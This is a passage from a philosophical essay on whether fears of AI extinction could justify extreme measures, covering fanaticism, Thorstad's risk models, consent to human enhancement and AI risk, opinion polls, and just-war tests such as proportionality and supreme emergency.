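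*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999^2. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

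Any theory of how to value such gambles must be *reckless*, *timid* or *non-transitive*. On a reckless theory, one should accept the final ticket, which is fanaticism. On a timid theory, there is a point at which no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

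Most people who reject fanaticism choose some form of timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas examine three ways of defending it:

- **There is an upper limit to value.** Once a life or a world is good enough, adding more hardly improves it. But if the limit applies to the world as a whole, a great deal of happiness in remote galaxies long ago could make it almost worthless to rescue people from poverty today.
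- **We should be averse to risk.** Ordinary caution isn't enough to stop the trades, because a sufficiently large prize overcomes it. The caution has to become so extreme that even a vast prize adds almost nothing.
- **We should ignore tiny probabilities.** If we describe any outcome in enough detail, its probability is tiny, so this rule could make us ignore everything. We could instead ignore only the extreme best and worst cases, except to break ties, but Beckstead and Thomas think that this leads to an especially implausible kind of timidity.

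*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that fanaticism is worth accepting because rejecting it has such severe consequences. Someone who rejects it must turn down attractive trades, and may have to let events in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect, determine which of two gambles is better today. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2023) defends the Egyptian argument against later objections. But recklessness also has odd consequences. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a reckless theory prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite good.

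I can't see a comfortable way out for either side, but the people choosing extreme measures have a more practical problem. In the devil's game the probabilities are given, whereas in practice nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 10^−20 chance that a measure prevents extinction from a 10^−20 chance that it causes extinction. Even a fanatic would need some reason to think the measure was more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it.

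### Are the probabilities tiny in this case?

Many people who fear AI think disaster is quite likely, so they don't need fanaticism, or any strange view about tiny probabilities, to justify acting on the danger. Torres quotes Ord's estimate of about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, and says Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of extinction is above 95 per cent.

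However, the chance of a disaster is different from the chance that a given measure prevents it. A treaty between the great powers might plausibly cut the risk by 10 percentage points, which would save 800 million present lives in expectation. Now suppose a couple choose an embryo in the hope that their child will solve alignment, and the chance that the child makes the difference between extinction and survival is one in a billion. If we count only present people, the expected benefit is eight lives, which is a good reason to welcome the child's talents. If we count Bostrom's 10^16 lives, it is 10 million, which could seem to justify an experimental procedure that was very likely to harm the child. So even if the couple were sure that AI was dangerous, they would be relying on a tiny probability.

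### If the danger never ends

Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future people depends on humanity lasting another billion years. *High risk, low reward* argues that anyone who thinks existential risk is high should doubt that humanity will last that long.

Thorstad's simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. If we survive the present century, the value of this century and all later ones comes to v/r in expectation. With a risk of 20 per cent a century, that is five centuries' worth. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises our chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

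f × r × v/r = f × v

Because r cancels, halving the risk this century is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A cut of one percentage point is worth less on a pessimistic estimate of the risk, about 0.05 centuries at 20 per cent compared with 0.5 at 2 per cent, because humanity would probably face another danger soon after escaping the first.

Five centuries is far short of a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million per century. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues more generally that correcting three common mistakes brings the value of reducing existential risk well below the leading estimates. Even so, in the simple model, cutting the risk from 20 to 18 per cent is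 worth a tenth of a century of everyone's life, which is more than most policies could achieve but not enough to outweigh every other consideration.

The usual reply is that we are living through a *time of perils*, an idea that Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. New technology makes this period dangerous, but if we get through it the risk will fall to a low level and stay there. Thorstad calculates what it would then be worth to cut this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, measured in centuries like the present one:

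| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk now can have very large value, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how it would become wise enough to cut the risk a hundredfold or more. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but technology creates much of the danger, and safety technology can be dangerous too. Settlements on other planets would protect us from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

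He sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance by giving control of civilisation to a single agent able to manage the other risks. That is a large omission here, because many people who fear AI also think an aligned superintelligence could make humanity safe. If they are right, a treaty that gained time for alignment work could be worth far more than one that only postponed the danger.

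Uncertainty also helps the pessimists. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. The reply also considers two estimates of extinction risk, 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent a year. If we think these equally likely, we should average the futures they imply, about 1,000 and 10,000 years. Their average, 5,500 years, corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.018 per cent, much closer to the lower estimate.

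The same reasoning applies to the table. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent, and that otherwise it never ends. Cutting the present risk from 20 to 18 per cent is still worth about 16 centuries. So pessimists only have to show that the danger has a reasonable chance of passing. I find this reply persuasive at 10 per cent. It becomes less persuasive as the chance shrinks and the imagined future grows, because it then relies on fanaticism again.

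### What an honest estimate must contain

Anyone defending an extreme measure should give at least two estimates of the risk, one with the measure and one without it. The estimate with the measure should account for how rivals, governments and the public would respond. The estimate without it should assume that other people continue with ordinary measures, because they probably will.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 30 per cent without an extreme measure. The measure has a 30 per cent chance of cutting that risk by 10 percentage points, a 20 per cent chance of raising it by 8, and otherwise does nothing. On average it cuts the risk by 1.4 points, which is equivalent to saving 112 million people alive today. If it also kills 50 million people, the expected net gain is 62 million lives. But if the chance of backfiring is 35 per cent, the expected cut is only 0.2 points, or 16 million lives,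 and the measure does more harm than good.

It's hard to see how anyone could reliably tell a 20 per cent chance of backfiring from a 35 per cent one. If Vold and Harris are right that nobody can check even one estimate of existential risk, checking the difference between two will be even harder. Anyone defending an extreme measure should therefore give ranges. If several people could act alone, the unilateralist's curse is a reason to require a wide margin.

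The estimate should also allow for mistakes in the analysis. Bostrom points out that when experts calculate a very small chance of disaster, the chance that their calculation is seriously flawed may be much larger. A government's advisers might say that an airstrike has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a nuclear war. If there is a 1 per cent chance that their analysis is badly wrong, and a 10 per cent chance of war in that case, the overall chance of war is at least one in a thousand.

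Finally, the defender should give the result both with and without future generations, and say what would change it. If only present people are counted, the measure in the example stops being worthwhile when its chance of backfiring passes about 30 per cent. Counting all 10^16 future lives makes the 50 million deaths negligible, but raises that limit only to 37.5 per cent. Above that, the measure makes extinction more likely, so counting more future lives only increases the expected loss.

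## Consent to being changed and to being put at risk

A measure can lower the risk of extinction on average and still wrong someone who never agreed to it. Whether consent is possible depends on who bears the risk. A healthy volunteer can consent to a brain chip, but an embryo can't consent to a change in its genes, and neither can the descendants who may inherit it. Someone could in theory ask everyone alive whether to build superintelligence, but they would never all say yes. So altering oneself, altering a child and endangering the whole world need separate justifications.

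### Adults who volunteer

In medicine, consent counts only if the patient is competent, understands the risks and the alternatives, and is free to refuse. A research volunteer may also withdraw at any time.

Nobody can tell a healthy volunteer what a Neuralink implant will do to her over thirty years, since nobody has had one for even three. She can still give valid consent if researchers admit that the risk is unknown, just as someone could consent to the first heart transplant. Withdrawing is harder once the device is in her body. More than 350 blind people received retinal implants from Second Sight. The company ran short of money and stopped supporting the implants around 2020, and nobody would repair or replace them.

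Competition can make refusal expensive. Suppose that 100 people apply for ten jobs, and that an implant gives its user a clear advantage but seriously injures one user in a hundred. The first applicant to have one gains. Once all of them have one, each applicant's chance is back at one in ten, and the surgery has injured about one person for nothing. Every applicant signed a consent form, yet they would all have done better if none of them had been able to buy the implant. (An implant that helped someone solve alignment would be different, because everyone would gain from the solution.)

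Fear of extinction also puts pressure on people. A patient who will die of cancer without surgery can still consent to it, partly because the surgeon didn't give her the cancer. Someone who accepts an implant because she fears AI can consent in the same way only if the people offering it describe the danger honestly and aren't adding to it. Musk's companies develop both the implant and a powerful AI, so they couldn't claim that someone who accepts the implant out of fear of AI is choosing entirely freely. A faster link to a computer also does very little about a misaligned AI, so a volunteer who wants one for protection probably misunderstands what it can do for her.

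In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes choices that no amount of information can prepare us for. One example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all tell you it is wonderful, but they are vampires now, and you can't find out what it is like without losing the tastes you would judge it by today. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. We usually choose by imagining each outcome and asking how much we would like it. In these cases we can't imagine one of the outcomes, and it is unclear whether to go by our current preferences or the ones we would have afterward. Paul suggests asking instead whether we want to discover who we would become.

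This is mainly a problem about choosing rationally. It doesn't take away the right to choose, since we don't usually think that new parents failed to consent to parenthood. But it is serious for any plan to enhance alignment researchers, who are supposed to keep the values that made people trust them. A volunteer can accept the risk that her tastes will change, but a change in her loyalties could put other people at risk, and she can't consent to that for them.

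Doctors have already had to decide when to ask for consent from a patient whose treatment affects his judgment. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a man with Parkinson's disease who had an electrical stimulator in his brain. He could move when it was on, but he was manic and ran up debts. Turning it off left him clear-headed but bedridden. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to leave it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

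Kitamura applies a proposed limit on brain-machine interfaces to consent, and argues that an interface that takes part in its user's decisions may make her consent less authentic. The argument assumes that a person's own brain must do any processing that directly determines whether her consent is valid. A user with a very powerful implant could therefore face decisions too complicated for her to consent to. Kitamura expects that adding brain tissue grown from stem cells would raise the limit, at some risk to the user's identity.

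No experiment supports the assumption, and it may be too strict. A patient who relies on a computer's estimate of her chances of surviving an operation can still consent to it. It matters more who controls the machine and whether she can check its estimate. An implant that made her enthusiastic about the manufacturer's next upgrade would undermine her consent to the upgrade even if it did very little processing. The Parkinson's doctors' precaution would help too, provided switching the device off was safe and someone other than the manufacturer asked the question.

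### Deciding for a child

No child consents to her genes or her school. Defenders of heritable enhancement conclude that lack of consent can't be a decisive objection, since parents who leave an embryo alone are also choosing for it. In 2001 Julian Savulescu argued for *procreative beneficence*, the principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Intelligence is an obvious trait to select for because it helps with so many ways of living. Others argue from parents' rights. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that the law professor Donrich Thaldar wants courts to treat heritable editing as part of constitutionally protected reproductive autonomy.

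Selecting an embryo is easier to justify to the resulting child than editing one. If her parents had selected differently, she wouldn't exist, so it is hard to say that their choice harmed her unless her life is not worth living. Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. An edited child would probably have existed without the edit, so if it makes her ill, she can complain that her parents and doctors made her worse off.

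We might ask instead what the child would later accept. Almost anyone would accept an edit that saved her from a fatal childhood disease. A 2 per cent risk of a serious disorder is much harder to justify for a few extra IQ points, especially if she might have been happy without them.

Nobody yet knows how risky editing a human embryo would be. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two new studies that edited human embryos with unprecedented precision by changing single letters of DNA. But Wits University explains that embryologists can test only a sample of an embryo's cells, because testing them all would destroy it, and the untested cells may lack the edit.

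A flawed genetic edit in one family might persist for centuries without spreading. Someone who carries one copy of the altered gene has a one-half chance of passing it to each child, so if everyone has two children, an average of one person in each generation carries it. The fear that one family's mistake would permanently enter the human gene pool is therefore easy to exaggerate, but the danger would be far worse if a million couples bought the same flawed edit.

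A further objection to enhancing children as a response to AI is that they would be enhanced to do a particular job. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that a person whose parents had designed her could not see herself as the sole author of her own life. Parents have always had plans for their children, though, and just as a daughter can refuse to take over the family farm, an enhanced daughter could become a violinist instead of an alignment researcher. But if only one in fifty chose to work on alignment, it would take 5,000 enhanced children to produce 100 researchers. Pressing them to choose alignment would produce more researchers, but it would also undermine the best argument for enhancing them, which is that it gives them more options.

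### He Jiankui and the law

He Jiankui had written consent from the parents whose embryos he edited, but it did little to justify the experiment. The consent form described the work as an AIDS vaccine project, disclaimed responsibility for unintended edits, and required couples who withdrew at a late stage to repay the team's costs. The fathers had HIV, which in China kept them from ordinary fertility treatment, so the project offered them something they could hardly get elsewhere. The twins didn't need the edit, because clinics can wash sperm to prevent infection. The court that jailed He for three years found that the team had forged its ethical review documents. A signature isn't enough, so someone independent has to check what the parents have been told, what they lose by refusing, and whether the child needs the procedure.

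No country explicitly permits heritable editing, and Hunt counts 70 where the law is against it. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* adds that 29 have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty, and defends such prohibitions as protecting equality and the wellbeing of children and preventing a new eugenics. Countries have reached very different stages:

- **Japan** passed a law in July 2026 against implanting edited embryos. Jiji Press's *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited “Designer Babies”* gives the penalty as up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The ban takes effect in July 2027, according to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing*, and laboratory research remains legal.
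- **The United States** has blocked clinical use since 2015 through its annual spending bills, which stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* describes such a clause in the legislation for fiscal year 2027. The start-up Origin Genomics thinks it may be time to reconsider, as Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*.
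- **South Africa** has not decided. Its research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and a national dialogue in October 2026 began a wider consultation.

In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives three reasons for waiting at least that long: a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. The argument from medical need is strong for disease, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious disorder can already test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. It doesn't apply to someone who wants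 cleverer children so that humanity survives. But a moratorium on births from edited embryos would delay that person's plans less than it seems to, since laboratories could do the necessary safety research in the meantime.

In 2017 the US National Academies accepted that heritable editing might one day be permissible for serious disease, but their committee's co-chair, R. Alta Charo, summed up the rest of the policy as "No enhancement". KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017) reports that Marcy Darnovsky, who runs a genetics watchdog group, doubted this limit would last. She seems to have been right about what people would want. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a gathering of about 100 people in Berkeley, many of them interested in engineering smarter and stronger children as well as healthier ones. The Berkeley Genomics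 Project, which Benson-Tilsen co-founded, organised the gathering.

### Compulsory and secret moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu would make safe moral enhancement compulsory. They argue that human morality evolved in small groups, where people cared about their neighbours and could do only limited damage, whereas a few people can now kill millions. Since it is easier to destroy than to protect, a tiny malevolent minority may be enough to do so. To see why they don't want to rely on volunteers, suppose that a country contains 1,000 potential mass murderers, and that half the population accepts a treatment but only 50 of the 1,000 do. Even a perfect treatment would leave 950. If everyone had to take it and it worked 99 per cent of the time, 10 would remain.

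The philosopher John Harris argued in 2011 that people must keep the freedom to do wrong, because there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing. He borrowed Milton's description of beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and preferred education and better reasoning to biomedical treatment. Persson and Savulescu reply that a kind person who can't bring herself to torture anyone isn't less free than a sadist, and that even a real loss of freedom might be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe. Both replies seem right if the treatment merely made people kinder, but they are much weaker if it blocked particular choices.

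No treatment for moral enhancement exists, and people disagree about what one should do. In one experiment, the antidepressant citalopram made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others. Some would call that a moral improvement, but a utilitarian would call it damage, as might anyone who thinks an extreme measure is our only hope. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that the officials choosing the treatment would be as morally imperfect as everyone else. Moral enhancement may also leave much of the danger from AI in place, because that danger comes partly from well-meaning developers who misjudge the risk.

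In 2019 the bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argued that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert. He treats it as a public health measure and claims that a secret programme would do more for liberty and autonomy than an open one, because nobody would feel forced. But people who don't know about a treatment can't report its side effects or vote against the government that ordered it. Secrecy would hide the compulsion without reducing it, and would remove the most likely way of finding out that the programme was a mistake.

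### Who may put everyone at risk?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise. He asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing them all. They would refuse. Häggström thought that Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, had an even stronger duty of restraint, because nobody could calculate the risk, eight billion lives were at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, had asked few or none of the people concerned. GPT-5 caused no such catastrophe, but the decision to release it may still have been reckless.

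The taxi comparison understates what people might gain from early superintelligence. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) distinguishes relieving something bad from providing a *pure benefit*, which relieves nothing. We may drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, but we shouldn't endanger pedestrians just to make someone's pleasure more intense. Saving a taxi passenger five minutes is close to a pure benefit, whereas superintelligence might cure fatal diseases, so a defender of building it early has a stronger case than the taxi driver. But the paper also considers whether the people at risk agreed to it, whether they are the ones who would benefit, and who decides. The AI companies do badly on these points, because their executives decide and stand to make fortunes, while people who may gain nothing share the danger.

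Häggström accepts that some risk must be tolerable, because even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term *Faust parameter* for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and gives his own as 2 per cent. Häggström says only that his is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release had an independent 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases, since 0.98^35 is about 0.49. A Faust parameter is also only one person's limit, so Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2 per cent risk doesn't give consent on behalf of someone who would accept none.

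Giving everyone a veto would protect her but forbid nearly everything. Suppose each person affected by a project has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing to it. The chance that a thousand people all agree is 37 per cent, and for ten thousand it is about 1 in 22,000. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, adds that we shouldn't call it informed consent if people have no right to opt out. A veto wouldn't reliably make people safer either, since one person could block a hospital as easily as a chemical plant.

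Hansson himself proposes a fair exchange of risks. Everyone has a right not to be endangered by others, but this right can be overridden if the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly all of them benefit from being able to drive. AI development doesn't meet this condition. A farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on the staff of OpenAI. She might benefit from superintelligence, but nobody has guaranteed her a share, and compensation would be impossible if everyone died.

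The philosopher T. M. Scanlon would ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits the risk. This means comparing individual objections without adding them up. Take a vaccine that kills one person in a million and prevents a disease that kills one in a thousand. Everyone's prospects are better with the vaccine, so nobody can reasonably reject a principle that allows it, at least before anyone knows whom it will kill. With superintelligence, people's prospects differ. A dying man could object to a halt that takes away his last hope, and a healthy child could object to a launch that may take seventy years of life from her. Scanlon's test seems unable to produce a figure for the acceptable risk, but it counts heavily against letting whoever can build superintelligence decide for everyone else, since almost everyone has good reason to reject that principle.

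People who disagree about a risk may still agree on how to decide whether to take it. Häggström argues that AI companies need democratic consent, which would take elections centred on AI risk and voters who understand the subject. He says we have neither. Societies normally authorise disputed risks by voting, but most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, where only about 4 per cent of the world's people live. Children can't vote, and many of the governments that might sign a treaty on AI don't hold free elections. There are also limits to what a majority may impose, since it may tax a minority but not vote to kill it. Even so, a treaty debated by elected legislatures would have far more authority than a decision by a company's board.

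People who would stop AI by force need authority too. A halt would bind patients who might have lived to receive a superintelligence's cures, and an airstrike would kill technicians who had no say in it. Doing nothing leaves the decision to the companies, so it isn't neutral either. But some of these options are easier to reverse than others. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI's designers should put safety before moral correctness when the two conflict, partly because safety measures are typically reversible and the worst harms often aren't. The same reasoning applies to public decisions. Voters can lift a halt they regret, although too late for people who died during it, but nobody can reverse extinction. So a temporary halt needs less agreement than launching a superintelligence, and an airstrike, which is irreversible for the people it kills,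 needs more agreement than a halt without airstrikes.

### What people tell pollsters

Häggström cites press reports of two YouGov polls, one for the AI Policy Institute and one for the campaign group Control AI, as evidence of a "silent majority" for slowing down. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for restrictions, published a third poll in October 2025. On enhancement, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans about editing babies' genes and about brain chips, and Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked whether people would use genetic technology to raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college by two percentage points.

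| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to prevent superintelligence? | Yes 63%, no 16%, unsure 21% |
| Control AI, 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law ban developing "smarter-than-human" AI? | In favour 60% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | How should the development of superhuman AI proceed? | Not until proven safe and controllable, or never 64%; fast and unregulated 5% |
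| Pew, 2018 | 2,537 American adults | Is changing a baby's genes to make it more intelligent appropriate, or does it take technology too far? | Appropriate 19%, too far 80% |
| Pew, 2021 | About half of 10,260 American adults | Would brain chips for faster, more accurate thinking be good for society? | Good 13%, bad 56%, unsure 31% |
| Meyer and colleagues, 2023 | 6,823 Americans, split between services | Would you use this service for your child? | More likely than not: embryo selection 38%, gene editing 28% |

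Poll answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 64 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's poll includes both people who would welcome superintelligence once it was proven safe and people who would never accept it. In Pew's 2018 survey, 72 per cent approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 19 per cent approved of doing it to make the baby more intelligent. Far more than 19 per cent told Meyer and colleagues that they would probably use embryo selection for a small educational advantage, though that question was about a personal choice and assumed they were already having fertility treatment.

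Telling a pollster that you favour superintelligence isn't consent to its risks. The respondent may have thought about it for only a minute, hasn't seen the system or an honest estimate of its dangers, and can't withdraw if she changes her mind. She also can't consent for people who answered no, or for the billions outside the United States and Britain. This matters because the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus that it can be safe. The letter doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, and an opinion poll would be the easiest way to claim it.

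Polls are better evidence that consent is missing than that it has been given. As long as most respondents in the United States and Britain want limits on superintelligence, no company can plausibly say that the public has tacitly agreed to its plans. Even if the polls reversed next year and the company's product became popular, the company still wouldn't have permission from the people it might kill.

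## Necessity, proportionality and the right to act

Public agreement would not be enough to justify an extreme measure. Voters might approve an airstrike when inspections would have worked just as well, or one that had no real chance of working. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked when a danger allows people to do what is normally forbidden, mostly in discussing war and self-defence. Their answers differ in detail, but we can reduce them to five tests:

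1. There is a real and serious threat.
2. No less harmful measure would avert it (necessity, or *last resort*).
3. The harm done is not excessive relative to the harm averted (proportionality).
4. The measure has a reasonable chance of success.
5. Whoever acts has the authority to do so.

A measure can be proportionate without being necessary, or necessary without being proportionate. If a man with a knife is coming towards your house and locking the door would stop him, shooting him may be proportionate, but it is unnecessary. If shooting a thief is the only way to stop him from stealing your apples, it is necessary but disproportionate. An expected-value calculation can include the threat, the harm, the chance of success and the alternatives, but it leaves out whether anyone has the authority to act and treats harm to one person like harm to any other.

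Just war theory, which goes back to Augustine and Aquinas, also requires a right intention, so a government may not use a real threat as cover for seizing an oilfield. A company that sabotaged a dangerous competitor might not meet this requirement, because it would also stand to gain commercially.

### Who bears the harm

In *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people lose their normal protection against harm if they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm to others. He calls them *liable* to defensive force. Harm to people who are not liable has to meet a much stricter standard of proportionality than harm to people who are. For example, you may kill three men who are trying to murder you to save yourself, but you may not stop a single would-be murderer with a grenade that would also kill three passers-by.

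A person can be responsible for a threat without intending harm. McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. She is hardly to blame, but she chose to drive and knew that driving carries a small risk to others. McMahan thinks this makes her liable, so the pedestrian may defend himself even if doing so kills her. On this view, an engineer who trains a dangerous AI, sincerely believing it to be safe, could be liable too. A cleaner at the data centre has much less responsibility. A family living next door has none, and the same is true of most of the people who would die if the strike led to a nuclear war.

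Uncertainty about AI complicates this. If the system would have been harmless, it seems that the engineer was not responsible for any threat and that his killer killed an innocent man. But someone who points a revolver at you with one of its six chambers loaded has surely lost some moral protection against being harmed, even if the chamber that comes up is empty. The engineer resembles the gunman if the evidence shows that his work is very dangerous, but experts disagree about whether it does.

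Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) argues that only benefits connected with the reasons for fighting, such as ending an invasion, can help to justify a war's harms. A war might also pull a country out of a depression, but Hurka denies that this could help to justify the killing. By the same reasoning, a company that disabled its rivals' computers could count the lives it saved from a dangerous AI, but not the money it then made without competitors. Investors' profits likewise can't help to justify exposing strangers to a risk of death by building superintelligence quickly, although the prospect of curing those strangers' diseases might.

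Harms other than death matter as well. Knutsson argues that measures to prevent extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. A pivotal act that left a cruel group in permanent control could fail this requirement even if nobody died.

### Supreme emergency

Most people think that soldiers may never deliberately kill civilians. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer concluded, hesitantly, that Britain was right to break that rule when it bombed German cities early in the Second World War. He borrowed the term *supreme emergency* from Winston Churchill and said it requires a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind.

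Human extinction clearly meets the first condition, but the second, imminence, is harder to apply. Imminence normally matters because it shows that there is no time to try anything else. A country that expects an invasion next week can't wait for sanctions to work. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, the last chance to act might come years before the danger was imminent.

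It therefore seems better to ask whether this is the last good opportunity to act. But the earlier people act, the weaker their evidence is, and someone could claim at almost any time that the last opportunity is about to pass. The claim is also hard to refute later. If no disaster has happened after five years, whoever made the claim can say that the opportunity has passed and the disaster is still to come.

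Defenders of Walzer stress how little his supreme emergency doctrine permits. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, says it applies only to nations fighting a just war, and only to attacks necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Primoratz observes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that other just war theorists allow no exceptions to the protection of civilians.

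*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether the doctrine might be neutral, so that our enemies could use it too. In the case of AI, they probably would. A government that expected permanent subjection to whichever country first built superintelligence could claim a supreme emergency and attack the leading country's data centres. That country could make the same claim to justify attacking first.

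Walzer reserved the term "supreme emergency" for cases where a community has to kill innocent people intentionally. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, objects that people already face a supreme emergency if they have moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocents. If Neu is right, an air force can't avoid the problem by saying it was aiming only at the chips when it could foresee that the attack would kill the night-shift workers.

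Even a justified emergency is hard to end. Walzer thought the supreme emergency had passed long before the British bombing reached its peak. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025. Leaders can also declare an emergency on bad evidence, as the American and British governments did in 2003 when they justified invading Iraq largely by citing weapons that inspectors never found. Emergencies can be real, but these cases suggest that someone other than the person who gains the powers should decide when an emergency begins and whether it continues.

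### Is any threshold arbitrary?

Walzer's position is a form of *threshold deontology*, the view that moral prohibitions hold until the harm from respecting them passes a very high threshold. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) contrasts views that allow overriding a prohibition to prevent catastrophe with the traditional Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Walzer adds that the prohibition keeps its force even when we are right to override it, so a leader who orders such a killing should feel guilty.

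The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has argued that thresholds are arbitrary. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) summarises his worry that deontologists add them in desperation, to escape counterexamples, and that nothing in the theory supports them. Suppose that we may kill one innocent person to save 1,000 people but not to save 999. When 999 people are in danger, the killing is a terrible wrong, but it becomes permissible if one more person wanders into danger. Someone who wanted permission to kill could therefore get it by pushing a thousandth person into danger.

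Part of the reply is that a line can be real without being sharp. Some men are bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates them from men who aren't. We can also replace the fixed number with a ratio, so that killing n innocent people requires saving more than k × n. The thousandth person then has no special importance, but we still don't know what k is.

The exact number of lives that must be saved for each person killed hardly matters when the harm is small, because saving eight billion people would justify killing one under almost any threshold. It matters a great deal for a war. A war that killed 50 million innocent people but was certain to prevent extinction would save 160 times as many as it killed, which is enough if the threshold is 100 but not if it is 1,000. Both thresholds sound strict, and it is hard to think of an argument for choosing one over the other.

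### When the catastrophe is only probable

In practice, no measure is certain to prevent extinction. We could multiply the number of lives by the probability of saving them and compare the result with the threshold. Suppose that k is 1,000 and that a strike would kill 100 innocent people. It then has to save more than 100,000 lives in expectation. With eight billion lives at stake, the strike passes if its chance of preventing extinction is above

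100,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80,000

A 1,000 to 1 threshold would restrain almost nobody who feared extinction, even though it seems very demanding. The chance needed to meet it is so small that nobody could tell it from no chance at all.

Another approach is to require a minimum level of confidence that the killing is needed, whatever the stakes. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have raised a problem for such rules. Suppose that officials may bomb a site only if they are 90 per cent sure that it holds a forbidden project, and that they are 92 per cent sure about each of ten sites. The rule permits each strike, but if the errors are independent, the chance that the officials are right about all ten sites is 0.92^10, or about 43 per cent, so they will probably kill people at a harmless site. They should judge the whole campaign before they begin it, though they may not know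 how many strikes it will take.

A minimum probability also seems too strict in some cases. If there were a 40 per cent chance that killing 100 people would prevent extinction, few of us would insist on waiting for a 50 per cent chance. A sensible rule would probably demand less confidence as the harm prevented grows relative to the harm caused, but never accept a chance as small as 1 in 80,000. That rule is vague, but more useful than either of the precise rules.

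Expert disagreement makes it even harder to decide whether force is justified. Suppose a government may use force against a project only if the chance that the project will kill everyone is above 25 per cent. Three advisers put that chance at 1, 10 and 95 per cent. The government may act if it uses the average of their estimates, about 35 per cent, but not if it uses the middle estimate, 10 per cent.

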